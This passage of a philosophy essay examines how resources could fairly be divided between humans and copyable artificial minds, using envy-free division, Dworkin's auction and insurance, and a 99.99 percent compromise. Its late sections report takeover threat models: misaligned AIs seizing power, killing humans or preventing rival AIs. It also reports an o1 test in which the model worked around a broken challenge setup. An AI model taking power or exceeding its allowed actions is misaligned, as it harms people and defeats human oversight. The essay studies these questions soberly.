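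The effect of permits depends on what they limit. A cap on the number of minds alive at once gives a company at its limit a reason to delete old minds to make room for new ones, while a cap on the number made each year gives it a reason to keep existing minds running. States also have to decide who receives permits. If each new copy received its own permit, the limit would soon have no effect.

A bond would make the creator pay for a copy's upkeep. A copy in the laboratory from the section on contribution costs $2 an hour to run, or $17,520 a year. At 5 percent interest, a bond of $350,400 would cover this indefinitely. The bond would add little to the costs of a company that planned to keep a copy at work for decades, since it would be paying the $2 anyway. A company that wanted a mind for one afternoon would have to set aside the same sum, so the bond would mainly discourage creating minds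 for brief use. Companies might respond by pausing copies instead of deleting them, so lawmakers would have to decide whether a paused mind is entitled to run.

However, a bond that covers only running costs doesn't protect other people's equal shares. The creator would also have to give each copy a full share from its own holdings. In the example with ten humans and ten minds, a mind with 5 units could make a copy only after earning another 5. The humans would keep their 50 units unless they chose to trade them. Each copy would also start with as much as everyone else, which fits the ontogeny principle better than splitting one share among 99. The rule still favours minds that earn a lot, because they can make more copies, but they would do so with their own resources.

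All of these rules work least well when someone breaks them. An illegal copy has the same moral status as a legal one, so deleting it would punish the victim. But if the state supports the copy, creators have less reason to obey the rules. A person who abandoned a million copies would leave the public with a bill of $17.5 billion a year. Governments could try to stop illegal copying by tracking the large data centres needed to run so many minds, but countries would have to cooperate, and some of Caviola and Saad's respondents thought strong enough coordination was unlikely to come in time.

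Limits on human reproduction have an ugly history. During India's state of emergency in the 1970s, officials sterilised millions of people, many of them poor and pressured into it. Stopping an artificial mind from being copied doesn't injure anyone's body, and many people think a mind that never exists loses nothing. But a human majority could still use the limits to keep artificial minds few and weak, so the test from the garden-waste example needs to be strict. A limit would be fair only if humans would accept it for themselves, including for any human who learned to make copies.

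### Equal claims on what nobody made

John Locke argued that people can come to own unowned things by working on them, provided that they leave "enough, and as good" for others. This condition is called the Lockean proviso. Nozick's version, described earlier, requires only that nobody end up worse off. The political philosopher Hillel Steiner took a more egalitarian view in *An Essay on Rights* (1994). He argued that people own themselves and what they make, but that everyone has an equal claim to the value of natural resources. Anyone who takes more than an equal share would owe the excess to a global fund, which would pay it out equally.

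Suppose the 100 units are starlight, and ten minds collect 10 units each while ten humans collect none. If each unit would rent for $1,000 a year, the minds pay $100,000 into the fund. Each of the 20 claimants receives $5,000, so the humans get $50,000 in total. If the minds invent better uses for starlight and bid the rent up to $3,000 a unit, the humans get $150,000. The humans contribute nothing in either case, so pay for contribution would give them nothing. The minds keep whatever they earn beyond the rent.

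Humans would keep their equal claims even if they lost their work, because the claims depend on being a person and not on output. But productivity can still matter indirectly, since minds that earn more can pay for more copies. If each copy has an equal claim on the fund, 990 minds would leave the ten humans with $1,000 of the original $100,000 between them. Steiner's proposal would therefore need an endowment rule or some other limit on copying to protect humans for long.

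The philosopher Peter Vallentyne distinguishes equal shares of resources from shares that give everyone an equal opportunity for well-being. The second approach could give more to humans, who need more resources than software does to live equally well. But it would bring back the problem of comparing the welfare of very different minds.

Existing law rejects simple first possession in space, at least for governments. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids any country to appropriate outer space, the Moon or other celestial bodies by claiming sovereignty, using them or occupying them. It also calls the exploration and use of space "the province of all mankind" and requires countries to carry them out for the benefit of all countries. But it contains no formula for sharing what anyone finds there.

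Governments disagree about whether the ban covers materials a company has dug up. The United States passed a law in 2015 that lets its citizens own and sell what they extract from asteroids, and Luxembourg passed a similar law in 2017. The Moon Agreement of 1979 goes further than the 1967 treaty by calling for equitable sharing of the benefits of lunar resources, but the United States, Russia and China have not joined it.

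Artificial minds have no clear place in this system. The 1967 treaty makes each state responsible for what its companies and other private bodies do in space, so it assumes that every actor there answers to some government. If countries shared the benefits equally among themselves, a country that gave citizenship to a million copies would receive no more than before, and a mind without a country would receive nothing.

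## Envy-free division and markets with equal budgets

Equal shares work for money or starlight, but they waste resources when the parties want different things, as in the earlier example of farmland and desert. Envy-free division lets the parties receive different bundles.

Economists and mathematicians judge a division by three main tests:

- Proportional: each of n parties gets at least one nth of the total value, by its own valuation.
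- Envy-free: each party likes its own bundle at least as much as anyone else's.
- Efficient: nobody can gain unless someone else loses.

When the parties divide everything, an envy-free division is also proportional, as *Fair Cake-Cutting in Practice* (2018) explains. With three or more parties, a proportional division may not be envy-free. In a three-way division, for example, humans might receive what they consider a third of the total value and still prefer the share of a faction of artificial minds, which they value at half.

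The 100-unit example has only one resource, and both sides always want more of it, so the only envy-free division is 50 units each.

With several resources, two parties can use cut-and-choose, in which one party makes two piles that it values equally and the other picks one. Suppose humans put 60 of 100 points on Earth and 40 on the rest of the universe, while artificial minds put 1 point on Earth and 99 on the rest. Suppose also that any fraction of either resource is worth that fraction of its points. If humans cut, they might put five sixths of Earth in one pile and the remaining sixth with the rest of the universe in the other, making each pile worth 50 points to them. The minds take the second pile, which is worth about 99 points to them. If the minds cut, they can put Earth with 49.5 percent of the rest, and humans who pick that pile get 79.8 points. An honest cutter gets exactly 50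 points in either case, so each party does better as the chooser.

### Why equal budgets work

The economist Duncan Foley made the envy test well known in 1967. Thomson (2007) explains in his survey *Fair Allocation Rules* that a market where everyone starts with the same budget will pass the test.

Suppose each side gets 100 credits that can be spent only in this market, and an auctioneer adjusts prices until everything sells. The result is envy-free because either side could have bought the other's bundle with the same budget.

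The result is also efficient. Suppose another division made the humans better off and the minds no worse off. The humans' new bundle must cost more than 100 credits, or they would have bought it. The minds' new bundle must cost at least 100, or they could have bought it and spent the remaining credits on something more. Together the new bundles would cost more than 200 credits, but they contain the same things the two sides bought for 200, so no such division exists.

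In the example, Earth and the rest of the universe each sell for 100 credits. Humans get 0.6 points per credit spent on Earth and 0.4 per credit spent on the rest, so they buy only Earth.

Giving equal budgets to individuals rather than to each side makes little difference at first. Humans can still buy all of Earth with only 1 percent of the credits, because the artificial minds care so little about it. But if copying the minds reduced humans to one claimant in a thousand, humans could afford only a tenth of Earth.

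The proof assumes that parties always want more. This fails when any amount below some threshold is useless. Suppose six people share 100 units and each needs 20 to survive. If they split the units equally, each gets 16.7 and everyone dies. Giving 20 units each to five people saves those five, but the sixth envies them. No division is both envy-free and efficient. A lottery for the five shares would at least give everyone the same chance of survival.

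### Adjusted Winner

The political scientist Steven Brams and the mathematician Alan Taylor designed Adjusted Winner, a procedure for two parties. According to NYU's *Adjusted Winner* page, each party secretly distributes 100 points among the disputed items, and a mediator or computer then divides the items. The procedure never has to split more than one of them.

The procedure first gives each thing to the side that put more points on it. Humans get Earth, for 60 points, and the minds get the rest of the universe, for 99. The side that is ahead then hands things over until the totals are equal, starting with those that the two sides value most similarly. Here the minds give up a fraction r of the rest, where

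60 + 40r = 99(1 − r)

This makes r about 0.28, so humans get Earth and 28 percent of the rest of the universe. Each side values its own share at 71.2 points.

| Procedure | What humans get | Humans' points | Minds' points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split everything in half | Half of Earth, half of the rest | 50 | 50 |
| Humans cut, minds choose | 83% of Earth | 50 | 99.2 |
| Equal-budget market | All of Earth | 60 | 99 |
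| Adjusted Winner | All of Earth, 28% of the rest | 71.2 | 71.2 |
| Minds cut, humans choose | All of Earth, 49.5% of the rest | 79.8 | 50 |

All five divisions are envy-free, and all but the first are efficient. Divisions that give humans anything from none of the universe beyond Earth to almost half of it can therefore pass both tests. Choosing among them requires a further principle, and bargaining theory offers several. If both sides start from nothing, the market division is also the Nash solution, because it has the highest product of the two sides' points. Adjusted Winner gives each side the same fraction of its maximum, as the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule does. Equal points look fairer, but the minds lose about 28 points for humans to gain 11, and whether that is a good exchange depends on whether the two sides' points are worth the same.

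### Bundles instead of welfare

The envy test doesn't measure how happy anyone is, so super-beneficiaries have no extra claim, just as under Nash's rule. However much welfare they get from a star, they still have 100 points to declare and 100 credits to spend.

Ronald Dworkin, who objected to equalising welfare, adopted the test in 1981 to equalise resources instead. In his thought experiment, shipwrecked people on an uninhabited island receive equal numbers of clamshells and bid for everything there until nobody would prefer anyone else's purchases to their own. Dworkin's ideal relies heavily on the work of Foley and the economist Hal Varian, as an *Editors' Note* to a reply by Varian acknowledges.

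The same rule also ignores need, since humans get no extra clamshells for having bodies that take many resources to maintain. Dworkin dealt with need separately, through insurance, which he also used for differences in talent.

### When one side can work and the other can't

The economists Elisha Pazner and David Schmeidler proved in 1974 that an envy-free and efficient division may not exist when someone has to produce the resources.

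Suppose a mind can make 100 units in a day and a human can make 20. The mind values a day to itself as much as 60 units, and the human values a free day as much as 40. Efficiency requires the mind to work and the human to rest. The two bundles now contain free time as well as goods:

- The mind would rather have the human's bundle unless it gets at least 60 more units than the human.
- The human would rather have the mind's bundle if the mind gets more than 40 more units.

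No division satisfies both. If the mind gets 75 units and the human 25, each would rather be in the other's place. They can't swap, because the human would make only 20 units in the mind's job.

According to Thomson, Varian showed that an envy-free and efficient division exists if everyone has the same abilities or the same preferences. Thomas Piketty found that one also exists if less productive people need more compensation for giving up free time. Suppose the mind doesn't value being idle. The human then doesn't envy the mind as long as the mind gets at most 40 more units, and the mind doesn't envy the human as long as it gets at least as many units as the human. The human can therefore receive between 30 and 50 of the 100 units. This range would be the same if human work were worth nothing, since the human wasn't working.

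That is a large share for someone who produces nothing, but it depends on the mind not disliking work. In *Equity in Production Economies with Dedicated Factors*, Kranich (2017) studies resources that are useful only for production, as a mind's time would be if the mind had no other use for it. He finds that divisions that are both envy-free and efficient exist under standard assumptions, but argues that absence of envy is the wrong test of fairness for such resources.

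### Repairs

Economists have proposed several replacements for the cases where the test fails:

- Adjusting for productivity. In Varian (1974), in *Equity, envy, and efficiency*, a complaint counts only if the envious party would accept the other's goods along with the work of producing what the other produced. The human would need five days to match the mind's day, so the human's complaint doesn't count. Pazner objected that this lets people keep the rewards of inborn ability.
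- Equal full incomes. This treats everyone's time as part of the common stock, valued at what it can produce, and lets people buy back their own. The two days are worth 120 units, so each party has 60 to spend. The human buys a free day for 20 and has 40 left for goods. The mind can't afford a free day at 100, so it works and gets 60.
- Egalitarian equivalence. Pazner and Schmeidler suggested in 1978 that each party should be as well off as if everyone had the same reference bundle. If the mind gets 80 units and the human 20, each is exactly as well off as with a free day and 20 units. The reference bundle is imaginary, since nobody would make anything if both rested. Thomson notes that when there are three or more parties, one of them can end up with more of everything than another.
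- Balanced envy. Each party should envy as many others as envy it. The split of 75 and 25 passes, because both are envious. Critics point out that a division full of envy can pass too.

| Repair | Units to a human who can make 20 | Units to a human who can make nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusting for productivity, if each keeps what it earns | 0 | 0 |
| Equal full incomes | 40 | 50 |
| Egalitarian equivalence | 20 to 30 | 20 to 30 |
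| Balanced envy | between 20 and 30 | between 20 and 30 |

(The mind gets the rest of the 100 units in every row.)

A human who can't work gets between nothing and half, depending on whether the mind's ability belongs to the mind or to everyone. Envy-freeness doesn't determine who owns that ability, and the contribution rules had the same problem. People who think that talent belongs to the talented will find the last three rows unfair.

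### Dworkin's insurance

Dworkin rejected equal full incomes because, in an auction that includes labour, others would bid heavily for a talented person's time, and she would have to spend most of her clamshells to keep it. He called this the slavery of the talented. In the example, the human has every day free, while the mind can never afford a free day. *Talent, Slavery and Envy in Dworkin's Equality of Resources* (2004) defends the labour auction against his objection and argues that dropping it leaves an inequality between talented and untalented people that egalitarians can't justify.

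Dworkin instead imagined people who have equal budgets but don't know what their talents will earn, and asked how much insurance they would buy against low earning power. The state would collect the premiums as taxes and pay the claims as benefits. He thought few people would insure against failing to earn a film star's income, because the premium would force anyone who turned out to have a film star's talent to work constantly to pay it.

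The calculation could favor humans if there were many more artificial minds. If 1 percent of claimants will be unemployable humans, insurance that pays $60,000 a year costs an average of $600 a year per claimant. If half will be, it costs $30,000. But in the example of competing copies, the minds that earn only their running costs of $2 an hour couldn't pay even $600.

Pomona College's *Dworkin on equality*, a set of teaching notes, questions whether payments satisfy the envy test, since someone who can't work might still prefer the life of someone who can. Pomona College's *Freedom, Markets, and Well-Being* (2023) adds that nobody actually chose this insurance, and that the average policy might not cover what a disabled person needs. Williams and Otsuka debate the approach in *Equality, Ambition and Insurance*, where Williams defends it partly because it limits how much justice can demand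 from the better off, a limit that is otherwise hard to set.

The thought experiment is harder to apply between humans and artificial minds than among humans. A surgeon can imagine having been born clumsy, but it is unclear what it would mean for an artificial mind to have turned out human. We can still ask what a neutral party would buy before learning whether it would be human or artificial. But that party would need some attitude to risk, and humans and artificial minds may not share one.

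### Lies, designed wants and false identities

As Aziz, Brânzei and colleagues explain in *The Adjusted Winner Procedure* (2015), Adjusted Winner is envy-free, equitable and efficient if both sides report their valuations truthfully. But each side has a reason to lie. Suppose humans who know the minds' valuations claim to put only 2 points on Earth. They still win Earth, since the minds put 1 point on it, and they appear so far behind in points that the minds have to hand over 49 percent of everything else.

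| Points humans claim to put on Earth | Points minds claim to put on Earth | Humans' true total | Minds' true total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (true) | 1 (true) | 71.2 | 71.2 |
| 2 | 1 (true) | 79.7 | 50.3 |
| 60 (true) | 59 | 50.4 | 99.2 |
| 2 | 59 | 28.8 | 28.8 |

If both lie, Earth goes to the minds and most of the rest of the universe goes to humans, and each side would rather have the other's bundle. Aziz and colleagues found that there may be no pure equilibrium, meaning no pair of declarations that both sides would want to stick to. Cut-and-choose is also open to lying, and *Obvious Manipulations in Cake-Cutting* (2019) proves that it and several other classic procedures are "obviously manipulable". An honest cutter always gets exactly half, so a dishonest cut has a better best case.

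Minds that read human behaviour well would probably be better at these lies, but they may not need to lie. If developers trained the minds to care about Earth nearly as much as humans do, the declaration of 59 points would be true, and humans would get 84 percent of Earth and nothing else. Training the minds to want deserts and empty space instead would leave more of Earth for humans. Designers can therefore sway the division even if every declaration is honest, as they can with rules based on welfare.

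A company could also make the test meaningless by training a mind to want nothing but work. That mind would envy nobody, so a division that gave it nothing would pass.

A party can also cheat by pretending to be several. In *Fairness and False-Name Manipulations in Randomized Cake Cutting*, Tsuruta, Oka and colleagues (2015) start with two claimants who have identical tastes, so each must get half the cake. If one of them invents a third claimant with the same tastes, each of the three must get a third, and the cheat collects two thirds. With enough false names, a cheat could take nearly the whole cake. The researchers prove that a rule that gives nobody a reason to use false names cannot be proportional, nor can it be both envy-free and efficient.

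They also offer two solutions. One rule resists false names and stays envy-free, but it wastes so much that the amount a claimant receives can shrink exponentially as the number of claimants grows. The other is envy-free, proportional and efficient, but it assumes that a cheat can collect cake under only one name, which might be realistic if someone checked identities at delivery. *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms* (2023) adds that nobody can check for envy without knowing which names belong to whom.

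If a copy of an artificial mind has moral status, its claim is real and the copy is not a false name. But the auctioneer may be unable to tell a new mind from an empty account. Humans could use empty accounts too.

### Minds that feel no envy

A mind that has never felt envy can still take part in an envy-free division, because the test requires only that each party can rank the bundles. The word "envy" is misleading since, as Thomson notes, the test compares bundles and has nothing to do with resentment. He mentions more neutral names for similar tests, such as "permutation-proof". Some minds may also care about what others receive, perhaps because they dislike inequality. Velez argues in *Fairness and externalities* that the test still works for such parties if we ask whether anyone would prefer the division that results from swapping bundles with another party.

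Envy-freeness is a weaker safeguard when one party can't use the other's bundle. Suppose humans put all 100 points on Earth because they can't reach anything else. Giving them half of Earth then passes the test, even if the artificial minds get the other half and billions of galaxies, because humans value the two bundles equally. If humans could sell or rent the galaxies to the minds, they would want them for the price they would bring, and the division would no longer be envy-free. Envy-free division therefore protects humans much better if they can trade whatever they receive.

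Free time raises a similar problem. The test is whether the mind would like the human's free day, but a free day for a mind on fast hardware might contain years of thought. Comparing the two days requires deciding whether to measure time by the clock or by experience, and this choice could reverse who envies whom.

### Auctions for AI agents

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto propose using Dworkin's auction for today's AI agents in *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025). They expect agents to trade with one another faster than people can supervise, and worry that the people with the best agents will get the best deals. They cite a preliminary study in which more capable assistants negotiated better terms for their users.

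Under their proposal, each user would receive the same amount of a virtual currency, which their agents would use to bid for computing power, access to private datasets, specialised tools and priority for urgent tasks. The result should pass a version of Dworkin's test: no user would prefer another's purchases and unspent currency to their own. In a related example, two agents try to book the same holiday accommodation for the same date. One pays the other to give way, and the other can spend that currency on something its user cares about more.

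Tomašev and colleagues list several weaknesses. More capable agents may bid more cleverly or get more out of the same resources, so equal budgets don't guarantee a fair contest. People who have no agent, or don't want one, are left out. Fairness may also reduce the total benefit, and cultures disagree about what fairness is. If users could freely buy the virtual currency with ordinary money, rich users could outbid everyone else. They suggest that regulators may have to control such exchanges.

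The agents in this proposal bid on behalf of human users and have no claims of their own, so humans receive all the benefits by design. If some of the agents were artificial minds, they would need budgets too, and we would again have to decide how to count copies.

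## Does cosmic abundance make the division unimportant?

Every rule so far treats resources as scarce. An auction with equal budgets is pointless if everyone can have all they want. Resources from space might be so plentiful that humans could satisfy every want and still leave almost everything to artificial minds, in which case the exact division would hardly matter.

### How much there is

Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, according to Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. If the world's 8.2 billion people divided the Sun's whole output equally, each would have over 2,000 times as much power as all of humanity uses now.

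Astronomers estimate that the Milky Way has 100 to 400 billion stars, or between 12 and 49 for each living person. Other galaxies are harder to reach because the universe is expanding, and most are already too far away for anyone to reach. *Eternity in Six Hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) estimates that probes could reach about 116 million galaxies at half the speed of light and about 4 billion at 99 percent of it. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) puts the upper limit at around 20 billion galaxies and estimates that each year of delay reduces what we could reach by about one part in five billion.

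### The 99.99 percent compromise

Shulman and Bostrom compare three ways of dividing everything between humans and super-beneficiaries.

| Policy | To humans | To super-beneficiaries | How ordinary humans might rate it | How a total utilitarian would rate it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0% | Best | Very poor |
| B | 0% | 100% | Worst | Best |
| C | 0.01% | 99.99% | At least 90% as good as A | About 99.99% as good as B |

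In a galaxy of 100 billion stars, 0.01 percent is 10 million stars, or one for every 820 people now alive. If those stars were like the Sun, each person would have about 2.7 million times as much light as now falls on the whole Earth.

Policy C is attractive to people who don't know which side will prevail, or which side ought to. If the alternative were a coin toss between A and B, humans would have an even chance of losing everything, whereas C guarantees them 90 percent of the best outcome. A total utilitarian would also give up far more by tossing the coin than by conceding 0.01 percent of resources. Shulman and Bostrom add that a compromise should include measures against the mass production of miserable minds, even at some cost to humans, because almost every moral view treats such misery as terrible.

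Abundance could largely settle the division in the 100-unit example. Suppose humans value each unit equally up to 0.01 units and have no use for more. Nash's rule would give them the full 0.01 unless the artificial minds' threat point, the amount they could secure alone, exceeded 99.98 units. Equal shares would give humans 50 units, 49.99 more than they could use. Only the utilitarian rule might still leave them with nothing, if the minds would gain more from that 0.01 units than humans would.

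### How quickly human wants run out

Shulman and Bostrom say only that C "may" be 90 percent as good as A for ordinary humans. The actual figure depends on how people value enormous increases in wealth.

If welfare rises by the same amount each time resources, measured by energy, grow tenfold, humans could keep a tiny share of a galaxy and still get most of the possible gain. Humanity now uses about 20 trillion watts. A galaxy of 100 billion stars like the Sun would supply about 2 × 10^24 times as much, which is a little over 24 tenfold increases. If humans kept only 0.01 percent of it, they would give up four of those increases and still have a little over 20, or 84 percent of the possible gain. With 20 billion such galaxies, the figure is 88 percent.

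| How humans value resources | Value of 0.01% of a galaxy, compared with all of it | Share needed to get 90% of the value |
|---|---|---|
| Ten million stars satisfy every want | 100% | 0.01% or less |
| Each tenfold increase adds the same welfare | 84% | 0.37% |
| Square root, as in the 100-unit example | 1% | 81% |
| Linear | 0.01% | 90% |

Economists who estimate how fast the value of extra money falls as people get richer often find a rate close to the second row, or a faster one, which favours the compromise. But these estimates come from people whose incomes differ by factors of hundreds or thousands, so they can't show how anybody would value a second galaxy.

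The square root makes the human share look much more important than the tenfold curve does, which is a reason to treat the 33.3 units from Nash's rule as an illustration and not as advice to claim a third of the universe.

### Humans who always want more

Population growth alone could use up the human share. If the number of people grew by 1 percent a year and each star supported 10 billion of them, humans would fill 10 million stars in about 1,600 years. If the stars were Sun-like and humans captured all their light, using it as efficiently as Earth does, filling them would take about 3,800 years. The compromise therefore satisfies humans permanently only if their population stops growing or they have good reason to limit it.

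Some people want the universe to contain as much art, knowledge or happiness as possible. The utilitarian mentioned earlier, for example, always wants more capital to create happy artificial minds. In the June discussion with Patel, Trammell also mentioned people who want religious or political influence, where rivals can outspend each other forever.

Such people may be rare, but by saving the most they could come to own nearly everything. Imas replied that few people want wealth for its own sake, and that the great industrialists ended up building libraries. Patel answered that they did so because they were going to die. Trammell attributes the usual breakup of fortunes to heirs squandering them or foundations spending them. Longer lives or stricter trusts could keep fortunes intact. Even if 99 percent of people were content with very little, the human share might then belong to those who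 wanted more.

How much these people lose by the compromise depends on what they want more of. Someone who wants as many human lives as possible loses 99.99 percent of what the universe could offer. Someone who wants as many happy lives as possible, of any kind, loses almost nothing if the artificial minds are happy and use their share to make more happy minds. If the minds feel nothing, or use the galaxies for something worthless, that person loses nearly everything too.

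In *No Easy Eutopia*, published by the research group Forethought in 2025, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that a future close to the best one possible is a narrow target. If value is linear in resources, and some uses of a star are far better than others, nearly all the stars have to go to the best uses to reach it. Suppose the best use produces 1 point of value per unit of resources, and an ordinary pleasant use produces 0.01. A world that puts 1 percent of its resources to the best use and the rest to the ordinary one gets only about 2 percent of the possible value, although everyone living there might call it paradise. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that an upper limit on value doesn't always make the target easier to hit, since on some views a small proportion of terrible lives would still greatly reduce a future's value.

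MacAskill and Moorhouse are more hopeful about trade in *Convergence and Compromise*. People who care mostly about their own lives and surroundings could give up distant galaxies and lose little they value, while people with linear values would give a lot in exchange for them. But they also warn that threats could destroy much of the gain, and that trade does little good if only a few people have the power to trade.

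These essays are about the total value of the future, not what each side is owed. Someone can think the compromise is fair to humans and still regret how the other 99.99 percent is used.

### Things that space can't supply

There is only one Earth, and a percentage doesn't specify which resources humans get. Ten million distant stars would be poor compensation for people who had lost the place where they grew up and buried their parents. In the earlier envy-free example, humans put 60 of their 100 points on Earth. For humans with values like those, a tiny share that includes Earth could be much better than a large one that doesn't.

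Nearby resources are also scarce. *On Eating the Sun* points out that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within 4 light-years, and the next star, Proxima Centauri, is about 4.25 light-years away. To a mind that thinks a thousand times faster than a person, even a trip there at light speed would seem to take more than 4,000 years. Impatient minds would therefore want the Sun first, although it is a negligible part of the galaxy. Humans and artificial minds could come into conflict over the Solar System long before either needed the other 100 billion stars.

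Abundance doesn't make high status less scarce either. Shulman and Bostrom note that pleasure from relative status or from power over others is "structurally scarce". A human who owned a star would rank low in a society where the typical mind owned ten thousand stars. Some people would learn not to care, as most people today don't mind being poorer than a king. Others might find it humiliating to be wealthy but irrelevant.

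Each discovery can be made for the first time only once. Many scientists and explorers want to be the first to prove a theorem or see a new world, but much faster artificial minds could get to nearly all such things before them. Humans could keep some firsts by reserving places for themselves, just as people still hold running races although cars are faster. Reserving discoveries is harder, because the artificial minds would have to leave alone problems they could solve in an afternoon.

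Political control may matter most, because whoever makes the laws can change the division. Shulman and Bostrom observe that if digital minds were the great majority, one vote each would give them political control, including control over property and transfer payments. Humans who owned 10 million stars but had no say in the laws would keep them only as long as the digital minds allowed it. To protect their property, humans might need a veto or other political power far out of proportion to their 0.01 percent share, which would be hard to reconcile with equal votes.

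### Small differences in growth

In the earlier example, an equal split of capital didn't last because humans spent all their earnings. It wouldn't last even if they spent only slightly more than the minds. Suppose each side starts with half of all wealth, but human wealth grows by 9 percent a year and the minds' wealth by 10 percent, because people spend a little more. After 500 years the human share is about 1 percent. After 1,000 years it is about 0.01 percent, the figure in policy C, even though no one agreed to it.

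Humans would be far richer in absolute terms after 1,000 years of 9 percent growth. (No economy could really grow that much, but the fall in humans' share depends only on the difference between the two growth rates.) Trammell and Patel distinguish people who care about their "absolute future budget" from those who care about their place in the distribution. The falling share does not harm the first group as long as the minds respect their property.

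Growth can't go on forever in a finite region of space. Trammell and Patel expect natural resources, which now earn little, to earn nearly all of the world's income once solar panels and robot factories fill the available room. After that, nobody can catch up by working or saving more, and whoever has claimed the stars keeps the income from them, so a lead of a few decades at the start could become permanent.

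People who already have enough would be especially likely to fall behind, because they have little reason to save, take risks or send a probe to another galaxy. Their low demands mean the compromise would take few resources, but those demands would also leave humans with less and less power to defend it.

### Would powerful AIs leave us the sunlight?

Yudkowsky argues that the size of the Solar System is no reason to expect superintelligent AIs to leave Earth alone, because an agent may not give up even what it could easily spare. If an AI built a shell of solar collectors around the Sun, leaving a gap for Earth would mean giving up the same fraction of its income as $77 is of the fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French billionaire, who had $170 billion at the time. Arnault could easily spare $77, but he won't send it to a stranger who asks.

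Yudkowsky also rejects the reply that humans could buy the sunlight by trading. He describes two countries that both want hot dogs and buns:

- Freedonia needs 6 hours of work for 10 hot dogs and 4 hours for 15 buns. Sylvania needs 10 hours for either.
- If each country makes its own 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50.
- If Freedonia trades 30 buns for 15 hot dogs, it works 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

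Trade helps both countries, as it helped the tax lawyer and her accountant. But if Freedonia could take Sylvania's land and settle its own people there, the settlers would make Sylvania's 45 hot dogs in 27 hours instead of 45 hours. Comparative advantage shows that trading with the Sylvanians is better than ignoring them, but not that it is better than replacing them. Horses still had a comparative advantage in something after people started buying cars, but many were slaughtered because their work was worth less than the hay they ate.

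Yudkowsky's claim that an AI would want all the sunlight is more open to dispute. He argues that companies will replace an easygoing AI with one that works harder, and that a lazy AI might itself build a tireless one. He also says that an AI with a hundred goals probably has at least one that more energy would always advance a little further. As evidence that AIs can be tenacious, he cites a 2024 security test in which OpenAI's model o1 had to break into a program that had failed to start. The model started the program itself and made it print the secret text. This is weak evidence that an AI would want all the sunlight, since many persistent people have modest wants. His argument that some AI would be greedy is stronger, because a single expanding AI could be enough to put the sunlight at risk.

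In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, gives other reasons an AI might kill humans even when resources are abundant. It could use the energy in living things as well as the Sun's. It might also want to prevent humans from building a rival superintelligence. He notes that horses survive today because some people like having them around, and thinks making an AI care about humans in this way is an unsolved problem.

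### Would slight concern be enough?

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied to Soares that sparing humanity would use only between a billionth and a trillionth of an AI's resources, mostly because it would delay the AI's industrial expansion. Even very slight concern for humans would then be enough for an AI to spare them. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and Christiano points out that people spend far more than that on protecting nature, honouring gods they don't believe in and treating fictional characters well. He thinks an AI's preferences will probably be messy enough to include some concern for the civilisation that made it. Shulman broadly agrees, and adds that guarding each human with several superintelligent police AIs would take few resources compared with keeping the human alive, so the AIs needn't kill anyone to prevent a rival.

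Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* gives similar costs and tries to attach probabilities. It estimates an 85 percent chance that AIs that had seized power would have at least a small motive to keep humans alive. The motive might be their own concern, or trade with other civilisations that cared about humans. It puts the chance that such a small motive would fail at about 20 percent, which leaves roughly a 70 percent chance that the motive exists and is enough. Three things could make it fail:

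- The AIs might be impatient, so that even a month's delay seemed expensive.
- Several AIs might be racing each other, and any that stopped to protect humans would fall behind.
- Keeping humans alive might be such a low priority that the AIs never got round to it, as people never do many small, cheap things they would mildly like to do.

Even so, Redwood Research expects about half of all living people to die if misaligned AIs take over, partly because killing people might help the AIs win. Christiano likewise puts the chance of billions of deaths at around 50 percent. These are guesses about systems nobody has seen. One reader of the Redwood essay put the chance that such AIs would care even slightly about humans at 10 to 15 percent, rather than the essay's 85 percent.

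In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares give a better reply than the Arnault comparison. They argue that an AI could care slightly about humans in many ways, few of which humans would enjoy. Just as people who love nature might still remove the parasites that eat animals alive, an AI that valued humans might want to edit them. It might grant every wish, including someone's wish for the end of the world, or decide that all animals count as people and build a paradise for nematode worms. These examples, offered as illustrations rather than predictions, weaken the inference from "it cares a little" to "we will be fine", but they don't show that benign forms of concern are as rare as Yudkowsky and Soares believe.

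Arnault is an awkward example because, as a reader of Yudkowsky pointed out, he has given around $100 million to charity. That is about 0.06 percent of $170 billion, a larger share than humans would get under policy C, though Arnault chose the causes. Another reader added that an AI that cares only slightly about humans may not spend enough to keep them alive. If it would pay at most a dollar to save someone's life, that person dies once air and food cost more than a dollar.

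There is also a wide gap between survival and the compromise, policy C, which gives humans 100,000 times as much as a billionth of all resources. An AI that cared just enough to leave Earth in sunlight would not hand over 10 million stars as well. According to the Redwood essay, it might not even leave Earth as it is, since keeping people in a shelter, or as computer copies of their brains, would take fewer resources than preserving the oceans and forests.

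This debate is about AIs that have already taken control without anyone's consent. If humans and artificial minds reach an agreement while humans still have something to bargain with, humans don't need to rely on whatever kindness the AIs retain.

### Keeping the promise

Shulman and Bostrom think it is easier to describe a future in which both sides do well than to make it last. Policy C looks good to everyone while nobody knows who will prevail. Afterwards, much more numerous and capable digital minds could take back humans' 0.01 percent, and a strict utilitarian among them would think they should.

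Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds that want to uphold the arrangement and that design later generations to want the same. Such minds might protect humans as societies now protect groups that cost more to support than strict efficiency would justify. Their examples of such groups are the elderly, the disabled, white rhinos and the British royal family.

Designers could give artificial minds preferences that lead them to accept a deal favouring their makers. Many people would object if parents altered a child's genes to make it loyal to them. Shulman and Bostrom answer that a child has a natural default that parents could leave alone, while programmers have to give a mind some preferences. They also think designers might add the preference lightly enough to avoid the guilt and inner conflict that an engineered child could suffer. These replies are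 reasonable for a mild preference to leave Earth alone, but less convincing for minds that would otherwise want more for themselves, because preventing those minds from objecting doesn't show that the division is fair.

### Can a share that meets every need be unjust?

Suppose two sisters inherit a trillion dollars, and the executor gives one of them $100 million, or 0.01 percent, and the other everything else. The poorer sister will never be short of money, but she could reasonably ask why the executor treated her so differently.

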